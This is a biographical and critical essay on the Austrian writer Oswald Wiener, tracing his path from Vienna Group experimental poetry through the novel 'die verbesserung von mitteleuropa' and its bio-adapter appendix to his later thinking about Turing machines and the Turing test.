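# Oswald Wiener (1935–2021): from the Vienna Group to a theory of thinking based on Turing machines

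## Experimental writing in Vienna, 1935–1959

Oswald Wiener (1935–2021) was an Austrian writer who began as a jazz trumpeter and experimental poet and became a theorist of thinking. In the 1950s he belonged to the Vienna Group (Wiener Gruppe), five writers who used language as raw material for experiments. In 1969 he published a notoriously difficult novel, and for most of the next fifty years he asked how far one can understand human thinking as the work of a machine. He came to regard poetry and art as a kind of forerunner of scientific reflection, as he put it in 2008 (quoted in Mikulas 2020). The publisher of *Oswald Wiener's Theory of Thought* (2023), edited by Schwarz, Raab and Eder, writes that he turned from artist into researcher "out of sheer necessity". His early work shows the reason most clearly. Wiener and his friends wanted to find out what words do to people, but their experiments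 produced effects without explaining what went on in anyone's head.

### Jazz, university and the way into the circle

Wiener's interest in music came first. At seventy-nine, he told Hans-Christian Dany in an interview for the magazine *Spike* that he became interested in jazz at twelve, in 1947 or 1948, when he was living in a reform school. The Blue Danube Network, the American occupation forces' radio station for their soldiers, played one piece of jazz a week. The boys listened under the bedcovers on crystal sets, with earpieces stolen from telephone boxes.

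He took up the trumpet and played in several Viennese bands, working as a musician from 1953 to 1958 according to the short CV that accompanies one of his lectures (Wiener 2008). He also enrolled at the University of Vienna, where he studied law, musicology, African languages and mathematics, according to *Sprachexperimentator Oswald Wiener ist tot*, the obituary by the Austrian broadcaster ORF. He never tried for a degree in any of them. Cipani (2022), in *Zur Theorie eines », roman«*, a commentary on Wiener's later novel, argues that an essential part of his education came instead from the books and ideas his friends passed around.

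Wiener gave two accounts of how he met those friends. He told Dany that Konrad Bayer, a childhood friend, brought him into a circle of poets and artists. Cipani, drawing on a memoir that Wiener published in 2015, describes a chance meeting. Wiener had cycled to Basel for a stack of New Orleans jazz records, which soon attracted Bayer and two other enthusiasts, H. C. Artmann and Gerhard Rühm. The accounts do not quite agree, since Wiener would not have needed the records to meet a childhood friend. Artmann was the eldest by about a decade and read widely in foreign languages. Rühm was a trained pianist who also composed. The fifth member, the architect Friedrich Achleitner, joined them in 1955.

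It is slightly uncertain when Wiener joined the group. In *The phenomenon of the "wiener gruppe" in the vienna of the fifties*, the fullest first-hand history, Rühm (1997) recalls that his friends knew Wiener only as a trumpeter until he began to bring them poems, some time after Artmann led a street procession through the city in August 1953. Wiener's own CV dates his experimental poetry to 1954–1959, and Austria-Forum's encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Oswald* gives the same years. The exact date matters little, since there was nothing formal to join. Rühm insists that friendship held the group together and that nobody had to lay down a programme. A newspaper first called them the Viennese group of poets in June 1958, when Wiener's time with them was nearly over.

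### Starting again after the war

The Nazis had condemned modern art as "degenerate", and Rühm recalls that the big libraries had either never collected its most important documents or purged them. The young writers had to piece together Expressionism, Dada and Surrealism from privately owned books and a few anthologies. They often had to learn the authors' names before they could look for the books. Davis (2015), in *The Limits of Literary Language*, follows the scholar Klaus Kastberger in arguing that this made Vienna a peculiar case. Austria had hardly had an avant-garde before the war, so the first wave and its revival arrived there together.

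The cultural establishment did not welcome experimental writing. In May 1957 the magazine *Neue Wege* printed a short article by Rühm with two of his poems, along with Ernst Jandl's "speech poems", and the poetry editor lost his job in the scandal that followed. When the five members of the Vienna Group gave their first reading together that June, the police stopped it at midnight, when the audience was close to a brawl. In 1955 Artmann had written a manifesto against Austrian rearmament, which the nineteen-year-old Wiener signed with the others. The manifesto gathered twenty-five signatures, and seven people came to the protest march, which ended at the police station.

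Wiener wrote his own manifesto, the "cool manifesto", in 1954, but no copy survives. Rühm, who signed it, says that the friends practised indifference towards their surroundings, declared the banal to be the essential, and set out to show that standards of value are arbitrary. Rühm and Wiener declared everything possible to be literature and wrote jokes without punch lines. Wiener also composed texts in the style of official forms, collected lists and copied down shop signs. Rühm built poems from the vocabulary of crossword puzzles and signed public notices and obituaries.

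Cipani finds in the manifesto's title a "cold" attitude to choosing and reworking material, in which the writer does not tell the reader about himself but plays on clichés as if on a keyboard and leaves the reader to make sense of the result. According to the art historian Hal Foster (2004), in *Viennese Actionism*, the manifesto declared that artistic production must move away from objects. Neither Rühm nor Cipani mentions this point, and nobody can now establish what the text said about it. But Rühm was there, and the group's later work supports his account.

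### Four ways of experimenting

The most austere method was concrete poetry, which uses the look, sound and position of words in place of ordinary sentences. Rühm began early in 1954 with what he called constellations. He reasoned that a sentence ranks its words and commits them to conveying its meaning, and that even one neighbouring word narrows what a word can call to mind. In extreme cases, he therefore put only a single word on a tablet. Another of his concrete poems consists of the word "jetzt" (now), printed twelve times in different typefaces and sizes. The poem contains no statement, and the repetitions differ only visually.

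Wiener and Achleitner soon wrote concrete poems as well. The poet Eugen Gomringer, who had arrived at similar texts independently, printed work by Wiener, Achleitner and Rühm in a series of booklets that also included Brazilian, Japanese and German authors. The contact mattered a great deal to Achleitner and Rühm, but as Rühm remembers it, Wiener took little notice. Wiener went on from the constellations to more complex texts, writing a "first study" in 1958 and three more after it.

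Text montage started in 1956 with a Bohemian language textbook of 1853, which Artmann, a collector of grammars and dictionaries, had found. It contained a long series of simple practice sentences that followed no story or argument and so already read like strange verse. He and Bayer picked out the sentences they liked best and regrouped them a little. Rühm then joined in, and the three made "magische kavallerie" (magical cavalry) from the same book. The art consisted entirely in the selection and order of the sentences and the tension between neighbouring ones. The friends went on to use other books, throwing each other sentences "like balls". Some pieces also used chance. Cipani describes how they could phone strangers picked at random from the directory and work the conversations into the text.

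They composed some texts by explicit rules. The sculptor Marc Adrian suggested using the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, to reorder a prepared stock of words. Bayer worked with syllables, and Rühm carried over principles from serial music. They hoped such procedures would let anybody write poetry, and Rühm speaks of "poetry as an instruction manual" that would generate surprising sequences "mechanically". Wiener spent his early twenties among people who composed this way, before he had anything to do with computers.

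Austrian dialect verse was a cosy, patriotic genre, but the group made it strange by spelling words exactly as the Viennese pronounced them, using only the ordinary alphabet. The standard German "gesagt" (said) became "xogt", "gsoggt" or "gsokt", depending on how the author heard it. Readers have to sound the word out before they recognise it, so they first experience it as noise. Artmann's volume of such poems became a bestseller and made him famous, and he then began to drift away from the others. A rougher collection by Achleitner, Artmann and Rühm, to which Wiener did not contribute, met with hostility. At a reading in December 1959, people in the audience shouted "off into the gas chamber".

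Wiener's interests show most clearly in the two literary cabarets of 6 December 1958 and 15 April 1959. Krammer (2019) reconstructs several of the numbers in *Szenische Verbarien*. At the start of the first evening, the curtain opened on a dark stage while the lights came up in the auditorium. The performers sat in rows of three and watched the audience closely, as though it were the play.

In another number, Achleitner sat at a table with a bottle of beer and a glass while Bayer, out of sight, read a text about Achleitner drinking beer. The text switched between present, future and past tense, and Achleitner acted out only the sentences in the present tense. The audience could thus hear an event described before and after it happened. Wiener later wrote about how ridiculous a description looks next to the thing it describes.

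Wiener looked back on the cabarets in an essay that Rühm included in a 1985 anthology of the group's work. He calls the members language engineers and language pragmatists, and presents the evenings as tests of how words behave in particular situations and how far language can steer a concrete situation. The results were mixed. The performers meant to bore and annoy people until the hall gradually emptied, and for the second evening they planned to play until the last spectator had gone, using tear gas if necessary. But most of the audience was already on their side and would not be driven out. On the first night people stood all the way back into the corridor. The evening perhaps established only that a sentence or a gesture has no fixed effect, because much depends on what the listener brings to it.

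### Language as material that acts on people

Austria-Forum's encyclopedia entry *Wiener Gruppe* names three thinkers behind this work: Ludwig Wittgenstein, Fritz Mauthner and Max Stirner. Mauthner, whom Davis discusses at length, is the least known of them today and bears most directly on the early Wiener. In a large critique of language published in 1902, he argued that words and grammar are relics of old world views which people go on using uncritically, and that language thinks in us. If he was right, a poet who expresses his feelings is mostly repeating phrases that other people made, while a list of shop signs does so openly. Wiener told Dany that he had once believed much the same about himself, thinking that the existing culture, which he had discovered "under the name of language", had formed him in advance.

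The other half of the idea is that each listener has to produce the content of what he hears by a very complicated operation of his own. A spoken word, Wiener said in the same interview, is a series of vibrations in the air and conveys no content. He had been fascinated "back then" that something purely physical could create an opinion in another person. He said this after half a century of work on the theory of thinking, and he may have expressed it less clearly at twenty-two. Still, it agrees with what the group was doing on stage, and with an aim that, according to Cipani, Rühm traced back to the cool manifesto. Rühm contrasted the traditional "art of expression" with an "art of impression", in which the artist calculates the reactions the work will provoke.

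A long-standing objection to treating language as material is that words, unlike paint, always carry meaning. The critic Bernd Scheffer raised it in 1986 against the German poet Helmut Heißenbüttel, as Davis recounts. Scheffer argued that even the most reduced sound poem never quite loses its meaning, and that such texts succeed only because they end up relating to the world after all. This is a bigger problem for poets who wanted a pure language, free of reference, than for Wiener, because a text meant to act on people needs people who understand it. But it does expose a gap in his position, since he could arrange the words and observe the reaction but had no account of the understanding in between. Cipani describes his later development as a move from language to the machine as the leading metaphor, and this gap seems the most likely reason for it.

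ORF calls Wiener the theoretical head of the group, and Austria-Forum credits him with formulating its basic principles. Davis, however, states that none of the members published theory while the group was active. Rühm's 1957 article is an exception, but the claim seems to hold for Wiener. The members read philosophy and linguistics together, and their arguments often led to a new piece of writing. Davis thinks they were looking for answers to doubts about their own experience, and so had little reason to write treatises. Wiener's reputation as the group's theorist in those years therefore rests on the lost manifesto, his friends' memories and the essays he wrote afterwards.

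### The break of 1959

By the end of the 1950s, Wiener had turned against his own poems. He told Dany that they were a kind of imitation of Rühm's, at best one with different intentions. ORF reports that he destroyed his complete literary work in 1959. Rühm does not mention the destruction in his history, but he writes that around 1959–60 Wiener distanced himself from his earlier texts in a mood of general scepticism and refused to produce anything "literary" again.

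"Complete" can only mean what Wiener had in his own hands, since Gomringer's booklet was already in print and many of the group's texts were joint productions that also belonged to the others. In a line quoted in *Wiener Gruppe I* (Larios, 2013), Bayer said that in these joint texts the authors effaced themselves in favour of collaboration. The "kinderoper" (children's opera) of 1958 survived, and the group staged it in 1964. The Vienna museum mumok has used "wir wegbereiter" (we trailblazers), a piece by Bayer, Rühm and Wiener, to explain how the group saw its place in history. Rühm collected joint works and cabaret texts in an anthology in 1967 and enlarged it in 1985.

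Everything else we know comes from memory, much of it Rühm's. He edited both anthologies, wrote the standard history, and is the poet Wiener accused himself of copying. Wiener's side comes from his essays and late interviews, above all the conversation about his literary beginnings that takes up the first sixty pages of *Oswald Wiener's Theory of Thought*, by Wiener, Eder and colleagues. Without the poems, nobody can check whether Wiener judged them fairly.

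Wiener had refused to write, but within a few years Bayer talked him into further joint texts, and then into continuing the novel. In 1959, however, Wiener wanted the exact opposite of an artist's life, which to him meant a wife, children and a bourgeois profession, and he went to work for the office-machine company Olivetti.

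## Olivetti, the novel and the bio-adapter, 1959–1969

### Eight years among office machines

Wiener did well at Olivetti, where he learned the principles of programming. He told Dany that the company had been waiting for someone like him. Sources disagree about his exact rank, though he was clearly more than a clerk. Austria-Forum calls him head of the data-processing department, and Röller, in *Oswald's Hubble*, credits him with building up that division of the Austrian branch. Cipani calls him operations manager of the Vienna office, and ORF calls him a "computer expert". Studio International's *A.rtificial I.ntrospection O* (2026), a review of a recent exhibition in Graz, describes him as a "data entry specialist", which is probably a mistranslation of the German term for data processing. Austria-Forum dates his time at Olivetti to 1959–1967, while Röller gives 1966 as the end.

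Wiener had taken the job as a protest against his friends. After a year he could no longer stand the obsession with money and ever more expensive cars, and he began to write again. He kept the job and worked on his book in the evenings.

### Feedback and the homeostat

In 1959 Wiener stole a copy of *Cybernetics* from the lending library of the Vienna Information Center, which he described as a propaganda institute of the American occupation forces. Its author, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (no relation), had named a new study of control and communication in animals and machines. The word "cybernetics" had only just reached Central Europe, and nobody there knew exactly what it meant. Oswald Wiener did not entirely understand the book, and more than fifty years later he was still not sure that he did. In *Oswald Wieners interdiskursive Produktionspraxis*, a study of the novel,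 Mikuláš dates the start of Wiener's interest in cybernetic theory to 1956, which is hard to reconcile with this account unless he had picked up the ideas at second hand.

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback. A system measures the result of its last action, compares it with a target, and uses the difference to correct its next one. A thermostat does this when it switches the heating on in a cold room and off again in a warm one. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took the idea further in the late 1940s with his homeostat, a model of a system that returns to a stable state after every disturbance. He connected four electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. If a disturbance pushed a needle too far, a switch kept changing that unit's settings at random until all four needles came to rest.

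Cybernetics attracted Wiener, a former poet, because it promised to describe what happened between the words and the reaction to them. Thomas Eder, who edited the 2013 edition of the novel, explains that Wiener had given up hope of learning from linguistics and the philosophy of language what understanding is. In Eder's account, summarised by Höllwerth (2019) in *mein ideal. ich schreibe für die kommenden klugscheisser*, Wiener dreamed of ending his book with a formula two or three pages long, complete and free of contradiction, that would answer every question about thinking and understanding. No such formula appeared, and cybernetics too came to look unpromising as a way of rebuilding human thought. According to Eder, the book drifted into literature instead, and Wiener used it to mock other people's mistakes and show where there was no need to look for a solution.

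### A novel with a comma in its title

The full title is *die verbesserung von mitteleuropa, roman* (*the improvement of central europe, novel*). Wiener wrote most of it between 1962 and 1967. The Graz journal *manuskripte* printed a first version in instalments from 1965 to 1969, and Rowohlt published an expanded version as a book in 1969. The book is entirely in lower case, and its two hundred or so pages are all numbered in Roman numerals. The preface takes up about a quarter of the book. The rest includes a play in which actors beat up well-known public figures, a chapter called "cybernetics for all", an essay, several appendices and a bibliography.

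Stanitzek's essay on the title, *Komma* (2017), shows that the comma is part of the design. Many entries in the preface consist of a heading followed by a remark. The heading "psychology", for instance, is followed by "the inescapability of the sentence whoever reads this is stupid". Readers have already been insulted by the time they understand the sentence, which makes the entry a small example of a text that acts on people. The title has the same two-part form, so "novel" is as much a remark on "the improvement of central europe" as the name of a genre. Library cataloguing rules turned the comma into a full stop, and many scholars still copy the mistake. The title has little to do with the book's contents. Wiener writes that he lost interest in Central Europe for no particular reason, but that it was still a beautiful title.

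The bibliography looks scholarly but is partly a joke. In the introductory note, which Universität Freiburg's *Die Verbesserung von Mitteleuropa, Roman* reproduces, Wiener says he also began listing his other sources, including shop windows, conversations, faces, pornographic photographs and coincidences, but gave up because there were too many. One reader took appendix C literally when he read there that passages essential to understanding the book were missing, and he wrote to Rowohlt to ask how he could buy them.

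If a sentence did not hurt enough, Wiener looked for other words until it did, and when he felt that he should under no circumstances write something down, he wrote it. Most of this aggression is aimed at language. He writes that language runs right through the middle of us and lays down "narrow alleys" for the reality of our consciousness. He tells the reader, who lives by what others have invented, "you consist only of plagiarisms". He speaks of a holy trinity of language, state and reality. The later Wittgenstein had proposed that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and Wiener replies that this is sweet of him and no doubt well meant. He thinks that anybody who learns to speak correctly has already learned to obey, because words and their use are inseparable from the political order.

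He also tries to show how little language can capture. He spends about five pages describing a pencil, and elsewhere complains that he has no word for what a stretched rubber band does when someone plucks it at one edge.

Höllwerth objects to Wiener's political argument that democracy is total, and therefore totalitarian, because it founds the state on language. Dictatorships rest on language as well, and Höllwerth points to Victor Klemperer's study of how the Nazis used it. Erasing the difference between democracy and dictatorship little more than twenty years after the end of the Third Reich was careless at the least. Höllwerth also notices that the narrator is in an awkward position, because he needs two hundred pages of language to say that language is an instrument of subjugation. Wiener probably knew this, since the narrator rages at his own writing too. Late in life, Wiener called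 his old belief that language had formed him a delusion, and admitted to Dany that he had found fault everywhere except in himself.

His attack on science has held up better. Wiener calls cybernetics the fulfilment of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only what goes into an organism and what comes out. Both treat a person as a black box. Even an inner state is then only a certain relation between input and output, and the person's own experience of understanding is left out. He also expected cybernetics to be used politically, as a kind of therapeutic guardian that would bring people's outputs back to the norm. In a 1996 preface that Mikuláš quotes, Wiener wrote that he had trained himself to detect the restrictions imposed by "media", and only gradually saw that each person's own processes of understanding were the deeper problem.

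The novel sold well for such a forbidding book. Cipani counts three printings in 1969, totalling 8,000 copies, and a paperback edition of 20,000. The writer Peter Handke complained in *Der Spiegel* that Rowohlt had printed too few, and the artist Joseph Beuys sent Wiener a postcard calling it one of the few books since 1945 worth reading. The novelist Herbert Rosendorfer, who was less impressed, guessed that its readers were a few professors, some very keen students, one person writing a dissertation and a handful of eccentrics.

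### Inside the bio-adapter

The best-known part of the novel is appendix A, "der bio-adapter", which describes an imaginary machine in the flat tone of a technical report. The machine, which Wiener calls a "happiness suit", completely encloses its wearer. He had a typescript of the appendix by 1967.

At first the adapter talks to its wearer, introducing itself in sight and sound as a "pleasant conversation partner", in line with the findings of public relations. It conscientiously adjusts its behaviour to the wishes he expresses, and uses everything he says as a clue for testing his perception, his view of the world and his norms. Serving him and examining him are the same procedure, because the adapter can please him only by finding out how he works. Wiener told Dany that he had it speak like a benevolent older colleague. It would not need to act on the nerves if it could switch a belief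 on or off with words. The Vienna Group had already been interested in what a sentence does to a listener, and the adapter experiments with this continuously.

The adapter replaces the outside world with a simulation. It anticipates whatever the wearer does or thinks until, as Mikuláš puts it, the machine itself generates the wearer's will. The wearer still feels free and experiences every interference as a gift.

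Then the adapter starts on the body. The cultural theorist Karin Harrasser, whom Mikuláš quotes, describes how it takes the wearer apart and replaces his organs and limbs with circuit boards. He need not notice, because by now the adapter also supplies his experience of having a body. As the work proceeds, Wiener calls the human being a patient, a lump of slime, the adapter's "content" and finally a "bio-unit" in its circuits, and he begins putting words such as "outside", "things" and "objective knowledge" in quotation marks.

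The bio-adapter takes over the mind last, and commentators disagree about whether the human being survives this. In Harrasser's summary a consciousness remains, a "servo-narcissus" occupied only with itself. Höllwerth reads the final stage as the liquidation and replacement of the human being. Perhaps the ending is meant to produce this disagreement. If a machine has taken over everything a consciousness does, and keeps supplying it with contented experiences, an observer has no obvious way to tell whether the wearer has survived or the machine is continuing without him.

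Wiener dedicated the appendix to the artist Walter Pichler, who had built a helmet with a small television screen that cut its wearer off from his surroundings. Pichler called it a "portable living room". Wiener said the helmet was enough for him to dedicate the text to Pichler, who had declared everything to be architecture just as Wiener had declared everything to be language, but he named two other sources for the ideas. Accounts of the bio-adapter sometimes treat it as a reply to the helmet, and Studio International describes the bio-adapter as something worn on the head.

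### Could a computer have saved Ptolemy?

One source was the idea of society as a homeostat. Wiener had noticed that cybernetics could prevent innovation, and he illustrated this with astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the earth stands still, and each planet moves round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. Wiener held that astronomers abandoned this system mainly because the number of epicycles kept growing and the calculations became more and more complicated. With a modern computer, Copernicus could have coped with the complications, and the old picture might have lasted perhaps a hundred years longer.

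Wiener is right that a computer could always have repaired the predictions, because enough circles upon circles can reproduce almost any regular path as accurately as one likes. But his argument fits the history less well. Copernicus used plenty of epicycles himself, and his predictions were not clearly better than the old ones. He objected that Ptolemy's planets did not move evenly around the centres of their circles and that the separate models did not add up to one system. Faster arithmetic would have fixed neither fault. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon's, which cannot happen if the planet always stays on the near side of the sun, where Ptolemy's followers had put it. Kepler spent years calculating the orbit of Mars by hand before he arrived at the ellipse, so a computer would have helped him at least as much as it would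 have helped the defenders of the old system.

It is still true, more narrowly, that when people judge a theory only by whether its numbers come out right, easy calculation removes one reason to look for a better theory. Wiener thought this was happening in physics. He said in 2014 that simulations calculate on several incompatible levels and join the results with a fiction that nevertheless works. Weather forecasts had improved a great deal this way without explaining why. Simulation is a fairer example than Ptolemy, although physicists who use such a fiction generally know that it is one.

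Dany objected that Norbert Wiener had first treated feedback as an object of scientific study, and that the technologies devoted to security and uniformity came afterwards. Dany therefore asked whether cybernetics itself was to blame, or only how people used it. Oswald Wiener mostly blamed the American pursuit of profit, which demanded new technologies and higher revenues, while the ruling ideology, which he associated with the McCarthy era, adjusted the feedback loops to keep existing values in place. He would not say whether cybernetics tends towards conservation by its nature, but added that "in actual fact we haven't seen anything different".

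This reply concedes a good deal, because it turns a claim about how feedback works into an observation about who had been using it. A feedback loop holds a system to its target, but somebody can change the target. Ashby's homeostat supports Wiener's position better than his own reply did. It does innovate, in that it tries new settings until one works, but only to keep the same needles in the same place. A society built like that could produce new gadgets every year without ever reconsidering their purpose.

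### The adapter everyone already wears

Wiener's second source was a problem in the theory of knowledge. People have only representations of reality in their heads, which they improve, worsen and adapt. Evolution has fitted people to the small part of the physical world that matters for their survival, which their organs react to and their muscles can act on. This ready-made relation to reality, Wiener said, "is already a bioadaptor". On this view, the machine in the novel only takes over what the nervous system has always done.

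The comparison leaves out the consequences of error. Evolution gave people an incomplete picture of the world, but their mistakes about it can harm them. Someone who mistakes a cliff for a meadow falls off it. The wearer of the bio-adapter can be wrong about everything and come to no harm, because the machine keeps him safe whatever he believes. He therefore loses the means by which people correct their representations, and most of the evidence that he is inside a machine.

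### Vision, satire or warning

Many readers have taken the text as a prediction. Dany saw in it the closed world of social networks and Google Glass, in which people meet only reflections of their own desires. Horst Kurz, who wrote a dissertation on the novel in 1992, associated it with virtual reality, then the latest craze, and argued that a considerable part of industry was already trying to build some kind of adapter. An official English translation appeared only in 2019, fifty years after the original.

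The newest comparison comes from Huber (2026), whose article *Selbstseher mit Weitblick* in the Austrian newspaper *Kurier* quotes the passage about the pleasant conversation partner and asks who would not think at once of an AI chatbot. The likeness is close for the opening stage, when the adapter also converses with its user, tries to please, and uses what the user says to determine how to continue. The later stages are different because they depend on total enclosure, while a chatbot leaves its user's body and surroundings as they were. Huber finds that it never becomes quite clear whether the text is a bold vision, a satire or a warning, and remarks that those in power have mistaken complex works for building instructions before.

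The appendix's tone and some of Wiener's own remarks support reading it as satire. He told Dany that he made fun of the cybernetic "glue" in the novel, and that the adapter's intelligence and its invention of new needs were "pure fantasy". The literary scholar Massimo Salgaro reads the adapter as Wiener's answer to behaviourism and cybernetics. If a person were only inputs and outputs, a machine that supplied the right inputs would give him everything he could want, and the appendix develops this idea to its conclusion in a deadpan tone. Salgaro adds that the adapter could also describe capitalism.

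Höllwerth reads the text as a dystopia. The adapter seems to overcome the old oppositions between mind and matter, or language and reality, but only by abolishing the human beings for whom they were a problem. In a universe without people, nothing would have meaning, including Wiener's novel.

Of the three readings, satire explains the most. It accounts for the public-relations manner and the cheerful bureaucratic prose, which would be unnecessary in a plain warning. But it does not explain everything, because Wiener took the second of his sources entirely seriously and never claimed to have an answer to it. He also did not regard the bio-adapter as wholly sinister. In 2014 he said that one could also see it as an experimental workshop, and that billions of bio-adapters would not necessarily stop evolution.

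### "Art and Revolution"

On 7 June 1968 Wiener took part in "Kunst und Revolution" (Art and Revolution), the most notorious art event of post-war Austria, in lecture hall 1 of Vienna University. A socialist student union organised it with the Viennese Actionists, artists who used their own bodies as material and broke taboos in public. The announcement, preserved as mumok's *Ankündigung*, lists Wiener with Günter Brus, Otto Mühl, Peter Weibel and three others. Wiener also wrote the invitation, in which he argued that democracy keeps art as a "valve for enemies of the state" and tries to bribe artists into making work that supports it.

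Gfader (2012), in *Der Wiener Aktionismus und die Sechzigerjahre*, reconstructs the event. A student opened with a talk on art in late-capitalist society, and then several things happened at once. Wiener lectured on language and thought, Mühl spoke about the Kennedy family, and Weibel denounced the finance minister while the artist Valie Export switched his microphone on and off at the audience's command. Brus cut himself with a razor blade, drank his own urine, smeared himself with excrement and masturbated while singing the national anthem. Mühl then whipped a masochist, which was not on the programme. Lootsma, in *Kunst und Revolution*, writes as though all the participants had done these things together, but in Gfader's account Wiener only lectured.

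The tabloids called it the "Uni-Ferkelei", roughly the university piggery, and the police made arrests. The trial on 31 July 1968 lasted ten hours. Gfader, who cites that evening's radio news for the verdicts, reports that the court acquitted Wiener. Mühl received four weeks, and Brus received six months for offending against morality and modesty. The authorities had not taken Brus's passport, so he escaped to West Germany. He returned in 1976, after the Austrian president had commuted his sentence to a fine. ORF's obituary states that Wiener fled to Berlin from a six-month prison sentence, which is almost certainly wrong and seems to confuse him with his friend Brus.

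Wiener spent time in custody. Cipani says he was held for six weeks and finished the novel afterwards, while Lootsma says he was held for three months. The acquittal came less than eight weeks after the event, so six weeks is more plausible.

He still left the country, moving to West Berlin in 1969, the year his novel came out. sixpackfilm's *Art & Revolution*, a catalogue entry for a short film about the event, connects his emigration with the trial and the months of press attacks around it. Wiener remembered policemen tapping him on the shoulder in the street, showing their identification and telling him that the commissioner wished to see him at three o'clock.

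## Berlin, Canada and the first writings on machine thinking, 1969–1992

### A restaurant called Exil

In West Berlin, Wiener opened Exil, a bar and restaurant in the Kreuzberg district. Studio International names his partners as the artist Ingrid Wiener, who was his wife, and Michel Würthle. The name came from Artmann, and an artists' club in Vienna had already used it. Wiener told Dany that they took it up again because they really were in exile.

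Exil served proper meals seven days a week and became an art bar from eleven at night until six in the morning. Wiener recalled that only alcohol and coffee made money. Brus and Rühm were also in Berlin, and they gave largely improvised concerts with Wiener, the Swiss artist Dieter Roth and others under the name "Selten gehörte Musik" (rarely heard music). Röller dates Wiener's restaurant years to 1969–1975. According to the CV that the Heinz von Foerster Gesellschaft printed for his 2008 lecture, he worked in data processing and gastronomy until 1977.

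Wiener also selected and commented on a volume of Roth's early writings, calling his own contribution a heap of partly digested material. Röller describes the friendship as a contest in which Wiener kept forming ideas of how Roth worked and Roth kept escaping them, often by taking Wiener's theoretical distinctions so literally that they became useless. Between 1976 and 1979, Wiener tried something more orderly with the painter Maria Lassnig. He gave her spoken instructions and she drew the results, noting, for example, what came to mind when she heard the word "dog".

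He then went back to university, this time for mathematics and computer science. Röller says he studied at the Technical University in Berlin from 1979 to 1983, while ORF says he studied by distance learning at the Technical University in Vienna. Berlin is more likely, because Wiener lived there and Röller gives exact years and relies on a reference article by Eder.

Wiener then moved to Dawson City, a former gold-rush town in the Yukon in north-western Canada. Dany and Fotohof's *Oswald Wiener* (2023), a text for an exhibition of his photographs, date the move to 1984, while Wiener's CV and Röller give 1986. The CV is the closest thing to his own statement, though he may have spent long periods there before settling. The Wieners lived in a house in the forest and ran the Claims Café, which served Wiener schnitzel, apple strudel and, according to Fotohof, coffee from the only Italian espresso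 machine in the territory. In 1986 they and Valie Export made a documentary about the Yukon Quest, a long-distance sled-dog race. Fotohof attributes the move to Wiener's interest in extreme nature and climate and his wish to get away from an "avant-garde" culture that he knew he could not entirely escape.

### The dandy as a philosophical problem

In 1982 Wiener published an essay on the dandy, "Eine Art Einzige" (roughly "a kind of unique ones"), in a Munich anthology. The title probably alludes to Max Stirner's *Der Einzige und sein Eigentum* (*The Unique and Its Property*), a nineteenth-century defence of the individual against every general idea.

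Wiener told Dany that by a dandy he meant a philosophical problem, not a tailor's mannequin. His dandy wants to control other people, chiefly by talking to them. Wiener's example was Oscar Wilde, who could fascinate a circle of intelligent Londoners every evening by his manner of speech alone. To control people, the dandy has to know how they will react, so he looks for the rules they follow and treats them as machines. Wiener calls this a sin against the Holy Ghost, because it denies that they are human.

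But if other people follow rules, the dandy presumably does too, and someone cleverer could do to him what he does to them. He suffers from this thought, so he experiments ruthlessly on himself and keeps the results secret. He hopes to become freer by learning his own rules, but Wiener considered this hope an illusion. Suppose, for example, that a dandy notices that he always contradicts his host, and one evening he agrees with him. He has broken one rule, but perhaps only by obeying another, such as always doing what nobody expects. An observer who knows the second rule can predict him just as well as before. He can repeat this as often as he likes without finding out whether anything in him escapes the rules.

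Studio International reports that Wiener returned to the subject in a 2017 lecture, where he called dandyism "a very specific form of resistance" to the idea that he was explainable. The curators of the Graz exhibition it reviewed go further and describe the dandy as someone who assumes that people are not fully explicable. Wiener's wording is better, because a man who was sure that nobody could explain him would have no reason to experiment on himself. Wiener also thought that after Turing a dandy would have to try to outdo the machine, which requires an exact idea of what a machine can do.

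### What Wiener meant by a machine

The exact idea came from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary device for calculating. Wiener later wrote a textbook on such devices with two co-authors. *Zen oder die Kunst eine Turing Maschine zu warten*, a review of the textbook by the Haifa mathematician Makowsky, reprints Wiener's definitions. Makowsky and Wiener had both contributed to a book on Turing machines ten years before.

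Wiener defines a finite automaton as a machine with a finite alphabet of symbols and a finite number of states, including one starting state and one or more final states. The machine works in discrete steps, and its current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it does next. In each step, which Wiener calls a move, the machine reads the symbol on the square of tape under its head, replaces it with another symbol or the same one, goes one square left or right, and enters its next state.

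For Wiener, a Turing machine works in the same way as a finite automaton, except that it has no fixed limit on the number of moves it can make or the length of its tape. This differs a little from the usual terminology, in which a finite automaton only reads its input and cannot write on the tape.

A machine that adds 1 to a number shows how little it needs. The tape holds the number 3, written as three marks, 111, with blank squares after them. The head starts on the leftmost mark, and the machine has two rules:

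| State | Reads | Writes | Goes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 1 | 1 | right | Searching |
| Searching | blank | 1 | right | Stop |

In its first three moves, the machine passes over the three marks without changing them. In the fourth, it finds a blank square, writes a mark there, steps right and stops. The tape now reads 1111, which is 4. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* also allows the head to stay still, but in Wiener's version it always moves. Martin Warnke describes a very similar machine in *Das Medium in Turings Maschine* and admits that it is almost too simple.

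The same two rules add 1 to three million as reliably as to three. Nothing in the machine corresponds to the idea of a number, and somebody with no intelligence could follow the rules. Yet according to the Church–Turing thesis, which most mathematicians accept, a Turing machine can compute whatever any fixed procedure can compute. The thesis makes the dandy's worry precise. If everything he does follows from some procedure, a suitable Turing machine could do it too, and he could escape this only by finding something in himself that follows no procedure.

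### Turing's test and the charge of behaviourism

In 1950 Turing proposed judging a machine by written conversation. The machine passes if an interrogator who exchanges messages with it and with a person cannot reliably tell which is which. Wiener discussed the proposal in his essay "Turings Test", which first appeared in 1984, probably in the magazine *Kursbuch*. According to the main text of the exhibition that Studio International reviewed, on which two editors of Wiener's work advised, he thought the test behaviourist because its result does not depend on whether anything in the machine corresponds to imagining, perceiving or understanding. He had made the same complaint about cybernetics in the novel.

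The curators add that Turing failed to take these inner qualities into account, which is unfair to him. In the same 1950 paper he discussed the objection that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything. He answered that nobody can feel what another person feels either, yet people politely assume that others think. Wiener's objection still stands, because he wanted to know how thinking works and could examine his own thinking from the inside. Turing's test may be perfectly good at identifying convincing talkers, but it ignores inner experience, which is the best evidence available about how thinking works.

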